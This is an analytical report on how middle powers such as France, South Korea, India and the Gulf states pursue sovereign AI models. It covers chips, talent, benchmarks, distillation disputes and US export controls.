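On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

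These sources may all have an interest in the answer, since an American official has reason to stress copying and people close to the Chinese companies the companies' skill. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says that distillation helps but is "not a panacea", and predicts that a crackdown on it would not decide how close open models stay to closed ones.

Distillation probably can't replace most of the work of training a model, because it supplies too little data. If each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be about 130 billion. That is less than 1% of the tens of trillions of tokens used to pretrain a leading model. A company that distils still has to pretrain its model, which takes engineers, chips and a great deal of other text.

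A small amount of data can still matter a lot late in training, when a model learns to use tools or work through long problems. Accurately estimating distillation's share would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and no such comparison is public. The crackdown offers a rougher test. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year while China's chip supply holds steady, distillation probably mattered more than Interconnects argues.

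Distillation may also have made Chinese models look better than they are. According to Interconnects, it helps Chinese developers do well on benchmarks, and closed models tend to be more dependable than open ones with similar scores. That would fit open models' longer lag on tests with private questions, though the lag could have other causes.

### Which of these advantages does a middle power have?

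No middle power has as many engineers as China, but automation reduces the number needed. If Leicht's 3,000 technical staff achieved the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, 750 people could do the same work. That would be 4% of France's identified researchers, 13% of South Korea's and 24% of the UAE's. The estimate is optimistic because it relies on experienced engineers' descriptions of their own work with Anthropic's models. It also doesn't cover founders and senior researchers, who would be the hardest to replace.

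France or South Korea can buy Nvidia's chips much more easily than a Chinese company can, subject to price, supply and American approval. A middle power therefore starts with better access to chips than DeepSeek had.

Copying closed American models through distillation would be riskier for a middle power than it was for Chinese companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. A government that broke those terms could lose access to models its businesses rely on, and most middle powers also depend on the United States for security.

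An open-weight model is a safer source of training data. If its licence allows distillation, a government can generate as much data as its chips allow, and no supplier can cut it off. The new model will usually be weaker than the one it learned from, so distillation won't take a country past the best open models. Distillation would work well for a small model that has to run cheaply in schools or clinics.

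Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco each have many laboratories close together, where researchers exchange ideas and take methods with them when they change jobs. No middle power has a cluster of that size. But Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Denmark together have about 120,000 identified researchers, more than half the American total. Chatham House describes European proposals to pool this talent through joint doctoral schools and shared access to data and computing power. Joint projects could spread practical knowledge in a way that a downloaded model can't, because every copy of the model starts with the same knowledge.

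## How far have France, South Korea and India got?

France, South Korea and India have all trained their own large models, but in October 2026 none was as good as the best open models from China. France has come closest, through one private company. South Korea ran a national contest to produce a model and is now planning a second, larger programme, because the frontier moved faster than the contest's target. India has more government projects than any other country, but its best-known models are much smaller.

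### What have governments built so far?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. A project qualifies if a government backs it with substantial public money and ties it explicitly to the national interest. By the middle of 2026 the index had 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments started 41 of these projects in the first half of the year. But 40% of the countries back only one project, and ten countries account for nearly 40% of all the projects.

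Infrastructure projects, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers access to chips, made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. But a project in the index may not have any chips yet. For example, 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputing centre for health research, has a budget of $97.1 million but no published number or type of chip.

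The investment totals in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* need the same caution, because they combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, which governments often don't distinguish. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

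Most of the model projects that name a starting point adapted a foreign open-weight model. Meta's Llama is the most common base, used by 14 of the 25 projects that disclose one. CNAS estimates that about 40% of all model projects train from scratch, but the index lists 21 out of roughly 63, or a third, so the share depends on how projects are counted. All of the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

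A small model can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. This gives Ticino a tool it controls, which meets the goal of a domestic fallback but doesn't bring Switzerland closer to the frontier.

### France

France's position depends almost entirely on Mistral AI, founded in 2023. On 6 October 2026, Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. The company trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres and published the weights at the end of October.

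Training took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for this hardware, the run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of Schwab and colleagues' threshold for a frontier developer.

#### How good is the model?

The preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in early October. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but put it behind open models from four Chinese developers. The finished model scored 26 on the same index, although Mistral had improved it after the preview.

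The score fell because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on 27 October. The new version has harder tests, and 60% of it relies on private questions or answers. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on it, and the best open models whose weights were already public scored 32. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) ranked Mistral's score of 26 tenth among 23 models.

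Mistral's preview was one point behind DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on the old version of the index, but the finished model is six points behind an updated V4.1 Flash on the new one. Open models generally lost ground to closed ones when the questions became private, and Mistral seems to have lost more than DeepSeek did. The new index also tests different skills, so the wider gap doesn't prove that Mistral tuned its model to public tests.

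No one has published a lag in days for Mistral Large 4. It must be longer than the 93 days that Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Kimi scores higher on the new index, at 46. A French ministry that wanted the most capable model it could run on its own machines would therefore choose Kimi, which is Chinese.

Mistral disputes that it is behind. When it released the weights, it called the model the best open-weight model for coding, partly because of its score on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. In Mistral's comparison, its model scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%. But Artificial Analysis, which ran the same benchmark with its own harness, gave V4.1 Flash 28%. Since the choice of harness or settings can change a score by almost nine points, a 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that Mistral's model is better.

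Mistral also claimed that its score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, was the highest of any open-weight model. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had published a score of 67% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest of any model, open or closed. Mistral's claim was correct at the time because Kimi's weights were not made public until six days after the claim.

The model's best result is in cybersecurity, where it scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. No other model scored higher, but several leading closed models scored close to zero because they refused to do the task. As Maier points out, the result therefore partly measures willingness rather than skill. That willingness is still useful to a government, because a security agency responding to an attack can't wait for a foreign company to decide whether its request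 is legitimate. Mistral gives vetted partners, including state authorities, a version with fewer restrictions.

#### Who controls the chips?

The chips that are running in France are a small fraction of those that companies and governments have announced.

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adastra 2, part of a state supercomputer | 112 AMD chips | Running since 2024 |
| Mistral's training cluster in Europe | 3,800 Nvidia chips | Running |
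| Mistral's loan-financed data centre | 13,800 Nvidia chips | Financed in March 2026 |
| Mistral's expansion across Europe | Up to 1 gigawatt | Target for 2030, with almost nothing built by August 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites | First ones due around mid-2028 |

Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy the 13,800 chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). The 3,800 chips in the training cluster may be part of that order, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice. If each of the 13,800 chips is as powerful as two or three H100s, together they have about 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had in December 2025.

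Mistral's planned gigawatt would power 500,000 to 600,000 chips at the ratio in Leicht's plan for an allied developer, about 40 times the number Mistral has financed. The company is raising money for it by selling the computing power before it exists. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes contracts of about five years that customers can't leave early. The first five buyers include Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

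Another of the five is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines and a large investor in Mistral. Its order shows that it wants Mistral to succeed, but the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake.

In July, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Such a deal makes the data centres easier to finance, but while it lasts, an American company will be using chips that any count by location would list as French.

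The French government can't simply direct any of this capacity. It owns supercomputers such as Adastra, has the customer's rights that Caisse des Dépôts bought, and holds shares in Mistral through its investment bank, Bpifrance. In a crisis it could probably get more by law, but in ordinary times it has to ask or pay.

#### Money and people

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in what it called the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. The €3 billion would pay for about a month of Anthropic's computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

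The South Korean electronics company Samsung led the round. The other investors named in Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* include a European fund set up to help companies grow, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and the American firms BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's chips, is therefore also one of its owners. Mistral's capital is less French than its headquarters and engineers, though foreign shareholders don't necessarily control a company.

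Those engineers may be France's most valuable asset, because their experience of large training runs can't be downloaded. Mistral's staff have now kept 3,800 chips working on a single model. The leaders run far larger clusters, but France could supply a bigger project with people who have already done the work at a smaller scale.

Mistral also supplies other middle powers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts six national model projects built at least partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. But no government announced another such project after February 2025, even though European politicians talked about AI sovereignty throughout that year. More governments decided to train from scratch instead. Mistral Large 4 might reverse this. Its licence lets anyone download, modify and use the model, even commercially, but a company needs Mistral's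 permission to sell access to it.

### The European Union's plans

The EU's gigafactories are supposed to give European developers computing power that one country would struggle to pay for. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*). About two-thirds of that money still has to come from private investors.

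At Leicht's prices, €30 billion would buy and house roughly 350,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equal to about 900,000 H100s. The world had about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be around 300 million by mid-2028, when the first gigafactories are due to open. All seven together would then have about 0.3% of the world total. Chips will be better value by then, but even if the same money bought three times as much computing power, the share would be below 1%. If, in addition, the world total only doubled each year from now on, the share would be about 2%.

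The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed a much larger goal, which is for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, November 2026). All countries outside the United States and China now have about 12% between them. The gigafactories would provide only a small part of that 15%. Private companies would have to provide almost all of the rest, and those with the most money to build data centres in Europe are American.

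The gigafactories could still be useful. Even one of the seven, with about 50,000 chips, would have 13 times as many as Mistral used to train its best model. That is enough for a serious research programme a tier or two below the frontier, as long as the EU doesn't divide their computing time into small grants for hundreds of users.

### South Korea

In June 2025 the South Korean government started a contest to build a national AI model. It chose five teams, promised them chips and data, and planned to eliminate some at each stage. The winners were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Three teams are left, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

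#### A moving target

By autumn 2026 the South Korean government had begun to doubt the contest's design. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said its evaluation system was lagging behind global standards. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that in September his ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final round. Bae then promised that the contest would continue.

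He also announced a second programme, this one aimed at the frontier. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). Bae argues that South Korea needs both programmes. Factories and ministries want cheap, fast and secure models, and many don't need huge ones. But he also thinks the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become much wider.

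His critics doubt that the two programmes can stay separate. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners without users. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, wrote that the country lacked a strategy. He rejected the explanation that the world had changed, because American and Chinese models were already improving quickly when the contest began.

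Han has a point. A target of 95% of the frontier is harder than it looks, because a team has to improve as fast as the leaders do to keep meeting it. The percentage also depends on the test. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version of Artificial Analysis's index and 12 points behind on the new one. That model met the Korean standard on the old version if the leader scored 60 or more, but it reaches only 79% of the leader's score on the new version.

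The new money probably won't buy a place at the frontier either. If a sub-frontier programme costs $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion in its first year and 2.4 times as much each year after that, $3.5 billion would last about two years. South Korea could use it to build one good open-weight model and its successor, which might well be better than anything in the current contest.

#### Why did the highest-scoring team lose?

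Four teams competed in the second round. Motif Technologies, a start-up, had the best score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the ministry eliminated it. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 47 for Motif's model, 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. Motif filed an objection and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores.

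The scoring system explains how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, and the Artificial Analysis index for only 25 of those. If the ministry converted the scores in proportion, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was worth 2.5 points. Experts awarded up to 35 points and users up to 25, and the best and worst user ratings were 5 points apart. A different team came first in each of the three categories, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). A deputy minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif's technology was world-class but its model was less usable than the others.

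Some people suspected that contestants had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation.

Rewarding usability makes sense for spreading AI through the economy, but dropping the team with the strongest benchmark result is hard to defend if the aim is to catch up technically. The contest had both aims, and the new programme is partly an admission that it couldn't achieve both. Ryu described Motif as having a small research staff, so in South Korea, at least, the number of researchers did not decide who built the highest-scoring model.

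The August scores cannot be compared with Mistral's because Artificial Analysis changed its index twice in early September, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, and again in October. But Mistral's preview, which scored 38, ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, so no Korean model on the same list had done better. The Korean lag is therefore probably at least as long as the French one.

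#### Chips and people

The state is giving the three remaining teams about 1,000 high-end GPUs for the second half of 2026. They are Nvidia B200s, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획*. Officials put the cost at about 40 billion won, or $30 million, per team over six months. It is unclear whether the teams share the 1,000 chips or get 1,000 each, but the price suggests they get 1,000 each. The ministry would then be paying about $7 per chip-hour, which is expensive but more believable than the roughly $20 it would be paying if the teams shared them.

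SK Telecom's first contest model, A.X K1, shows what such an allocation can do, though the company had bought its own chips for it. The model has 519 billion parameters, uses 33 billion of them at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. CNAS reports that pretraining took around 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the frontier threshold and roughly a tenth of what Mistral used.

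A thousand B200s running for six months provide 4.4 million chip-hours. A training run like A.X K1's takes about 2 million chip-hours on H200s, which are slower, so a team could perhaps do four such runs. But it would also need chips for experiments, and SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, is larger, with 688 billion parameters. A Korean team that relied on the state's chips would have to get its model right in very few tries.

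South Korea has ordered many more chips than the contest uses. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the government and several large companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs, including up to 50,000 in projects led by the government. The deployment is planned over several years, and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai intend to use most of their share in their own factories and products. A team given 20,000 of the government's chips would have 20 times as many as it seems to get now.

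Concentrating people may be harder than concentrating chips. South Korea has fewer than a third as many identified AI researchers as France, and the contest split its specialists among several rival consortia. An industry official told Nam that the contest had increased the supply of skilled people, but each consortium had to solve many of the same problems separately. The ministry is considering incentives for finalists that join the frontier programme.

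The three teams have different goals. 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*, report that LG wants to compete with frontier models and considers much larger models unavoidable. SK Telecom is focusing on industrial use. Upstage plans to put its model into the web portal Daum and add other Asian languages. Only LG's plan resembles the goal of the new frontier programme, and LG had the lowest benchmark score of the four.

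### What counts as "from scratch"?

The Korean contest required teams to build their own models, which led to a dispute about how much of a model has to be new. In January 2026 Korean media reported that Naver, the country's largest internet company, had used the part of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen that turns images into numbers a language model can process. The ministry decided that the entry did not meet its independence requirement and eliminated Naver. A critic accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by China's Z.ai. Upstage denied this and publicly presented its training records, and the critic apologised.

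A model can count as "from scratch" even if its team didn't invent every technique it uses. CNAS's index counts A.X K1 as from-scratch, though it uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published in 2024. Mistral and the American companies also build on published ideas. Developers can borrow from others in several ways, which affect their independence differently.

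| What a developer borrows | What it still has to do itself | What it remains exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| A published design | Write the software and do all the training | Very little |
| Training examples written by another model | Train all the weights | Legal complaints, and errors copied from the other model |
| The weights of one component | Train the rest | Licence terms, and hidden flaws in that component |
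| All the weights | Adapt the model | The same for the whole model, and the need for a good successor |

Borrowing a component is usually good engineering. Naver saved computing power that it could use elsewhere, and nobody can take the downloaded weights away. But if Alibaba stops releasing such components, a team that borrowed one will have to learn how to improve it, which a team that trained its own already knows how to do. Borrowing also carries a security risk, because it is difficult to find out whether someone else's weights contain a deliberate flaw.

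How strictly a government limits foreign parts should depend on its goal. A hospital that needs a model next month should take the best parts available. A contest meant to train the country's engineers has a reason to make them do the difficult work themselves, even if the resulting model is worse. The Korean ministry wanted a model that was close to the world's best and had no foreign parts, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

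Starting from someone else's full model would probably have given South Korea a better model sooner. CNAS found every from-scratch model to be far behind the frontier, so the case for building them has to rest on what the builders learn and whether they could continue alone.

### India

India has 11 projects in CNAS's index, more than any other country. It added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. The states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha have also started projects. CNAS names India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes for computing power, models and data. France isn't among these examples but has a stronger model than any of them, so having programmes in all three categories doesn't prove that a country is strong in any one of them.

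#### Subsidised chips

India's main effort is the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024. Private cloud companies rent out their chips through a common scheme, and the government pays part of the rent for start-ups, universities and public bodies. According to the government, by early 2026 the scheme had more than 38,000 GPUs and users paid around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The mission doesn't depend on one company, as the French approach does, and it isn't mainly a contest like the Korean one.

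That is ten times as many chips as Mistral used to train Mistral Large 4, but the comparison overstates India's ability to train a large model. The total counts chips that private companies have agreed to rent out. They are of several types, they sit in different data centres, and many users share them, whereas a large training run needs thousands of identical chips with fast connections between them. The scheme is well suited to adapting open models, for which a university may need eight chips for a week.

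A subsidy of this kind may be a better use of public money than a single national cluster for a country that wants many people to learn by doing. It also helps with experiments, which are usually small. But it doesn't settle who sets priorities when a national project needs several thousand chips for months.

#### Sarvam and Param2

India's government presented two model families at its AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, trained its models from scratch with subsidised chips, and the largest has 105 billion parameters. Param2, built by BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities, has 17 billion parameters. Chavez lists BharatGen among the projects that train from scratch and release their weights.

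Sarvam's largest model is big for a national project, since two-thirds of from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, but it has only about a tenth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4 and a twenty-seventh as many as Kimi K3. Size is an imperfect guide to quality. Both Indian developers were also mainly trying to serve Indian languages, which global benchmarks hardly test. A model's ability to understand spoken Bhojpuri may matter more to the Indian government than a few extra points in competitive programming.

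Neither model's lag can be reliably estimated in months. Given their size, both are probably further behind the frontier on general ability than Mistral Large 4. Their usefulness could be judged by comparing them on Indian-language tasks with an adapted version of a strong open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the adapted model did better, India would struggle to justify further from-scratch training on grounds of quality.

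#### Do India's researchers leave?

India's net loss of 0.4% of its identified researchers in 2025 probably understates the problem. Stanford HAI's count would not include students who leave for American doctoral programmes before publishing anything, who are the people most likely to end up at a frontier company.

India has more than eight times as many identified researchers as South Korea, but its models aren't ahead of South Korea's. India is short of teams with experience of large training runs, and of chips for them to practise on. Sarvam and BharatGen have started to build such teams. Whether they can keep them will depend on salaries, which a chip subsidy doesn't raise.

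### Does any of them automate AI research?

None of the three countries is known to use open models to automate AI research on a large scale. Mistral's announcements, the Korean ministry's account of its contest and CNAS's overview of its index cover chips, benchmarks, languages and customers, but not teams of automated researchers. This omission is weak evidence, because companies rarely publish details of their internal tools, and Mistral's engineers very likely use coding agents every day. But a government that saw research automation as its way to catch up would probably have mentioned it.

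One reason for the silence may be that good enough open models are new. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis added to its index in October, gives models 70 scientific research tasks to carry out on a computer. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of them. The best model with public weights at the time completed 13%, and most open models completed less than 10%. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%, but nobody could download it until 4 November. The test covers science in general rather than AI research, but the results suggest that a programme restricted to open models could have automated little before then.

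Chips are the other obstacle. A Korean team with 1,000 chips could fit at most 125 copies of Kimi K3 on them, with none left for training. If the team gave a tenth of its chips to automated researchers, it would have 12 copies. That could still be worthwhile for a team that lacks engineers, since 12 copies can write and test code all day, but it would not change the team's position relative to a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

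Mistral is better placed. At 4 bits per parameter, its own model takes about 525 gigabytes, so a copy fits on four chips with 192 gigabytes each. A hundred copies would need 400 chips, about a tenth of the cluster that trained it. The company also has suitable work for these copies. In the three weeks between the model's preview and final release, Mistral continued reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, while it used 30% fewer output tokens. This kind of progress depends on many practice tasks that software can check, and downloaded models already write such tasks fairly well.

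South Korea and India could try the same thing without waiting for new data centres. The Korean ministry could set aside some of each team's chips for running an open model and require the team to report what it gained. India could offer a downloaded coding model to every user of its subsidised chips, many of whom have less engineering help than Mistral or LG. Either experiment would cost a few million dollars and would measure how much an open model speeds up a team that is short of both experts and chips. No company has published such a measurement so far.

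## What do the Gulf states gain from money and electricity?

France, South Korea and India are short of chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar can afford chips and have the energy to run them, but they have few AI researchers, so they should have the most to gain from downloaded models that can do research. But American companies will use most of the chips planned for the region, the US government can cut off the supply, and Iranian attacks damaged three data centres there in March 2026.

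### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The region's largest project is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that G42, the UAE's national AI company, would lead the project with American partners. If each chip needed as much power as in Leicht's budget, 5 gigawatts would run 2.5 to 3 million chips, about as many as his whole $500 billion allied programme would.

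The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. None of it was running in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which projects 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for early 2028. The first 200 megawatts are already late. A year earlier, the head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala had promised them for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The December date is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is a year old, and it based the estimate partly on progress at a similar data centre in Ajman that was more than a year behind schedule.

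The first 200 megawatts would provide the computing power of 253,000 H100s, about 25 times that of the cluster on which Mistral trained its best model. The full gigawatt would provide the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Most of this power will not be available to Emirati researchers. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE On Track for 2026 Launch* (2025) describes the cluster as dedicated to American companies.

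Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, describes the benefit to the UAE differently. He promises enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the ministries are customers of OpenAI, whose models would run on chips in Abu Dhabi. The government has a use for such a service because it wants AI agents working in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. But customers of a closed model can't retrain it or keep a copy.

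Electricity is also limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

### Who decides where the chips go?

A Gulf buyer needs American permission to import Nvidia's best chips. Until 2025 the United States blocked large sales to the region because it feared the chips would reach China, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). G42 tried to address that fear. It removed Huawei equipment to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and added monitoring to American specifications in February 2026, according to The Next Web. The UAE government also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

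American media reported in May 2025 that the UAE would get 500,000 advanced chips a year in return, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. The approvals that followed were much smaller. In October 2025, the United States approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that G42's licences were still unresolved. A month later, G42 got permission to buy up to 35,000 chips.

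A more generous US rule took effect on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out who in the UAE can receive advanced chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle | No licence needed |
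| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| State-owned corporations and other companies | Licence needed |

The American companies therefore have more secure access to chips in the UAE than the UAE's own AI company. G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status unless they "become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. If the sale went ahead, the UAE would keep its supply of chips by giving up control of the company that receives them.

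The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date, so it offers the best route to a national research programme. A ministry could buy its own cluster and run any open model on it. But the exemption doesn't cover contractors or organisations that receive government grants. The rule doesn't name the country's two main developers of open models, a research institute and a university, so they may have to rent chips from a listed company.

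Opinions differ on who got the better deal. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Washington relaxed its controls significantly and that it is unclear what it got in return. The Next Web stresses that the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and still can't buy chips on a permanent licence. Both points are fair, since the UAE now gets chips much more easily than in 2024, but G42's access has an end date and a future administration could rewrite the rule.

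The US government also wants to see how the chips are used. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an American promise of continued access "with demonstrable security compliance". G42 already keeps its chips in a specially regulated environment and is exploring a further monitoring system with its American partners.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

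Humain, the national AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, received the same 35,000-chip approval as G42 in November 2025. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 new megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The other 34 megawatts could run roughly 17,000 to 20,000 chips at Leicht's ratio. That is about five times as many as Mistral used for training, though the plan doesn't reserve them for research.

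Qatar has a much larger approval. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the state's AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) found no confirmed sale by early December.

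Qai could afford 100,000 chips and the data centres to house them. At Leicht's prices, they would cost $9 billion to $10 billion, about half of the $20 billion infrastructure partnership that Qai and the investment company Brookfield announced in December 2025. But Qatar has far fewer data centres than either of its neighbours, so it would have to build most of the capacity first.

### What did the war do to the data centres?

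After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes severe outages in banking, payments and business services after two of the three data centres in Amazon's UAE region went down. Amazon normally lets customers keep backups in other countries, but the UAE limited this with rules meant to give it more control over its data, which made its services easier to knock out.

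In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising them. The first phase would go ahead with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

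Gulf investors also have computing power outside the region. G42's subsidiary Core42 rented 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), and Qai plans to open a data centre on the estate of a British power station in early 2028. Both sites are much safer from Iranian missiles than data centres in the Gulf, but they are subject to American and British law.

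### Falcon, K2 and the other Gulf models

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes the Falcon models. In 2023 its Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, was one of the largest open-weight models. The institute then turned to smaller models. The Falcon H1 models, released in May 2025, have at most 34 billion parameters and combine the usual transformer design with a second mechanism that needs less memory for long texts.

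The research firm Counterpoint ranked the Middle East as the world's most mature region for sovereign AI in the first half of 2026 and credited the UAE's lead to Falcon H1, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. Mistral's preview was the best model from outside the United States and China in October 2026, so the ranking doesn't mean that Falcon is the most capable sovereign model.

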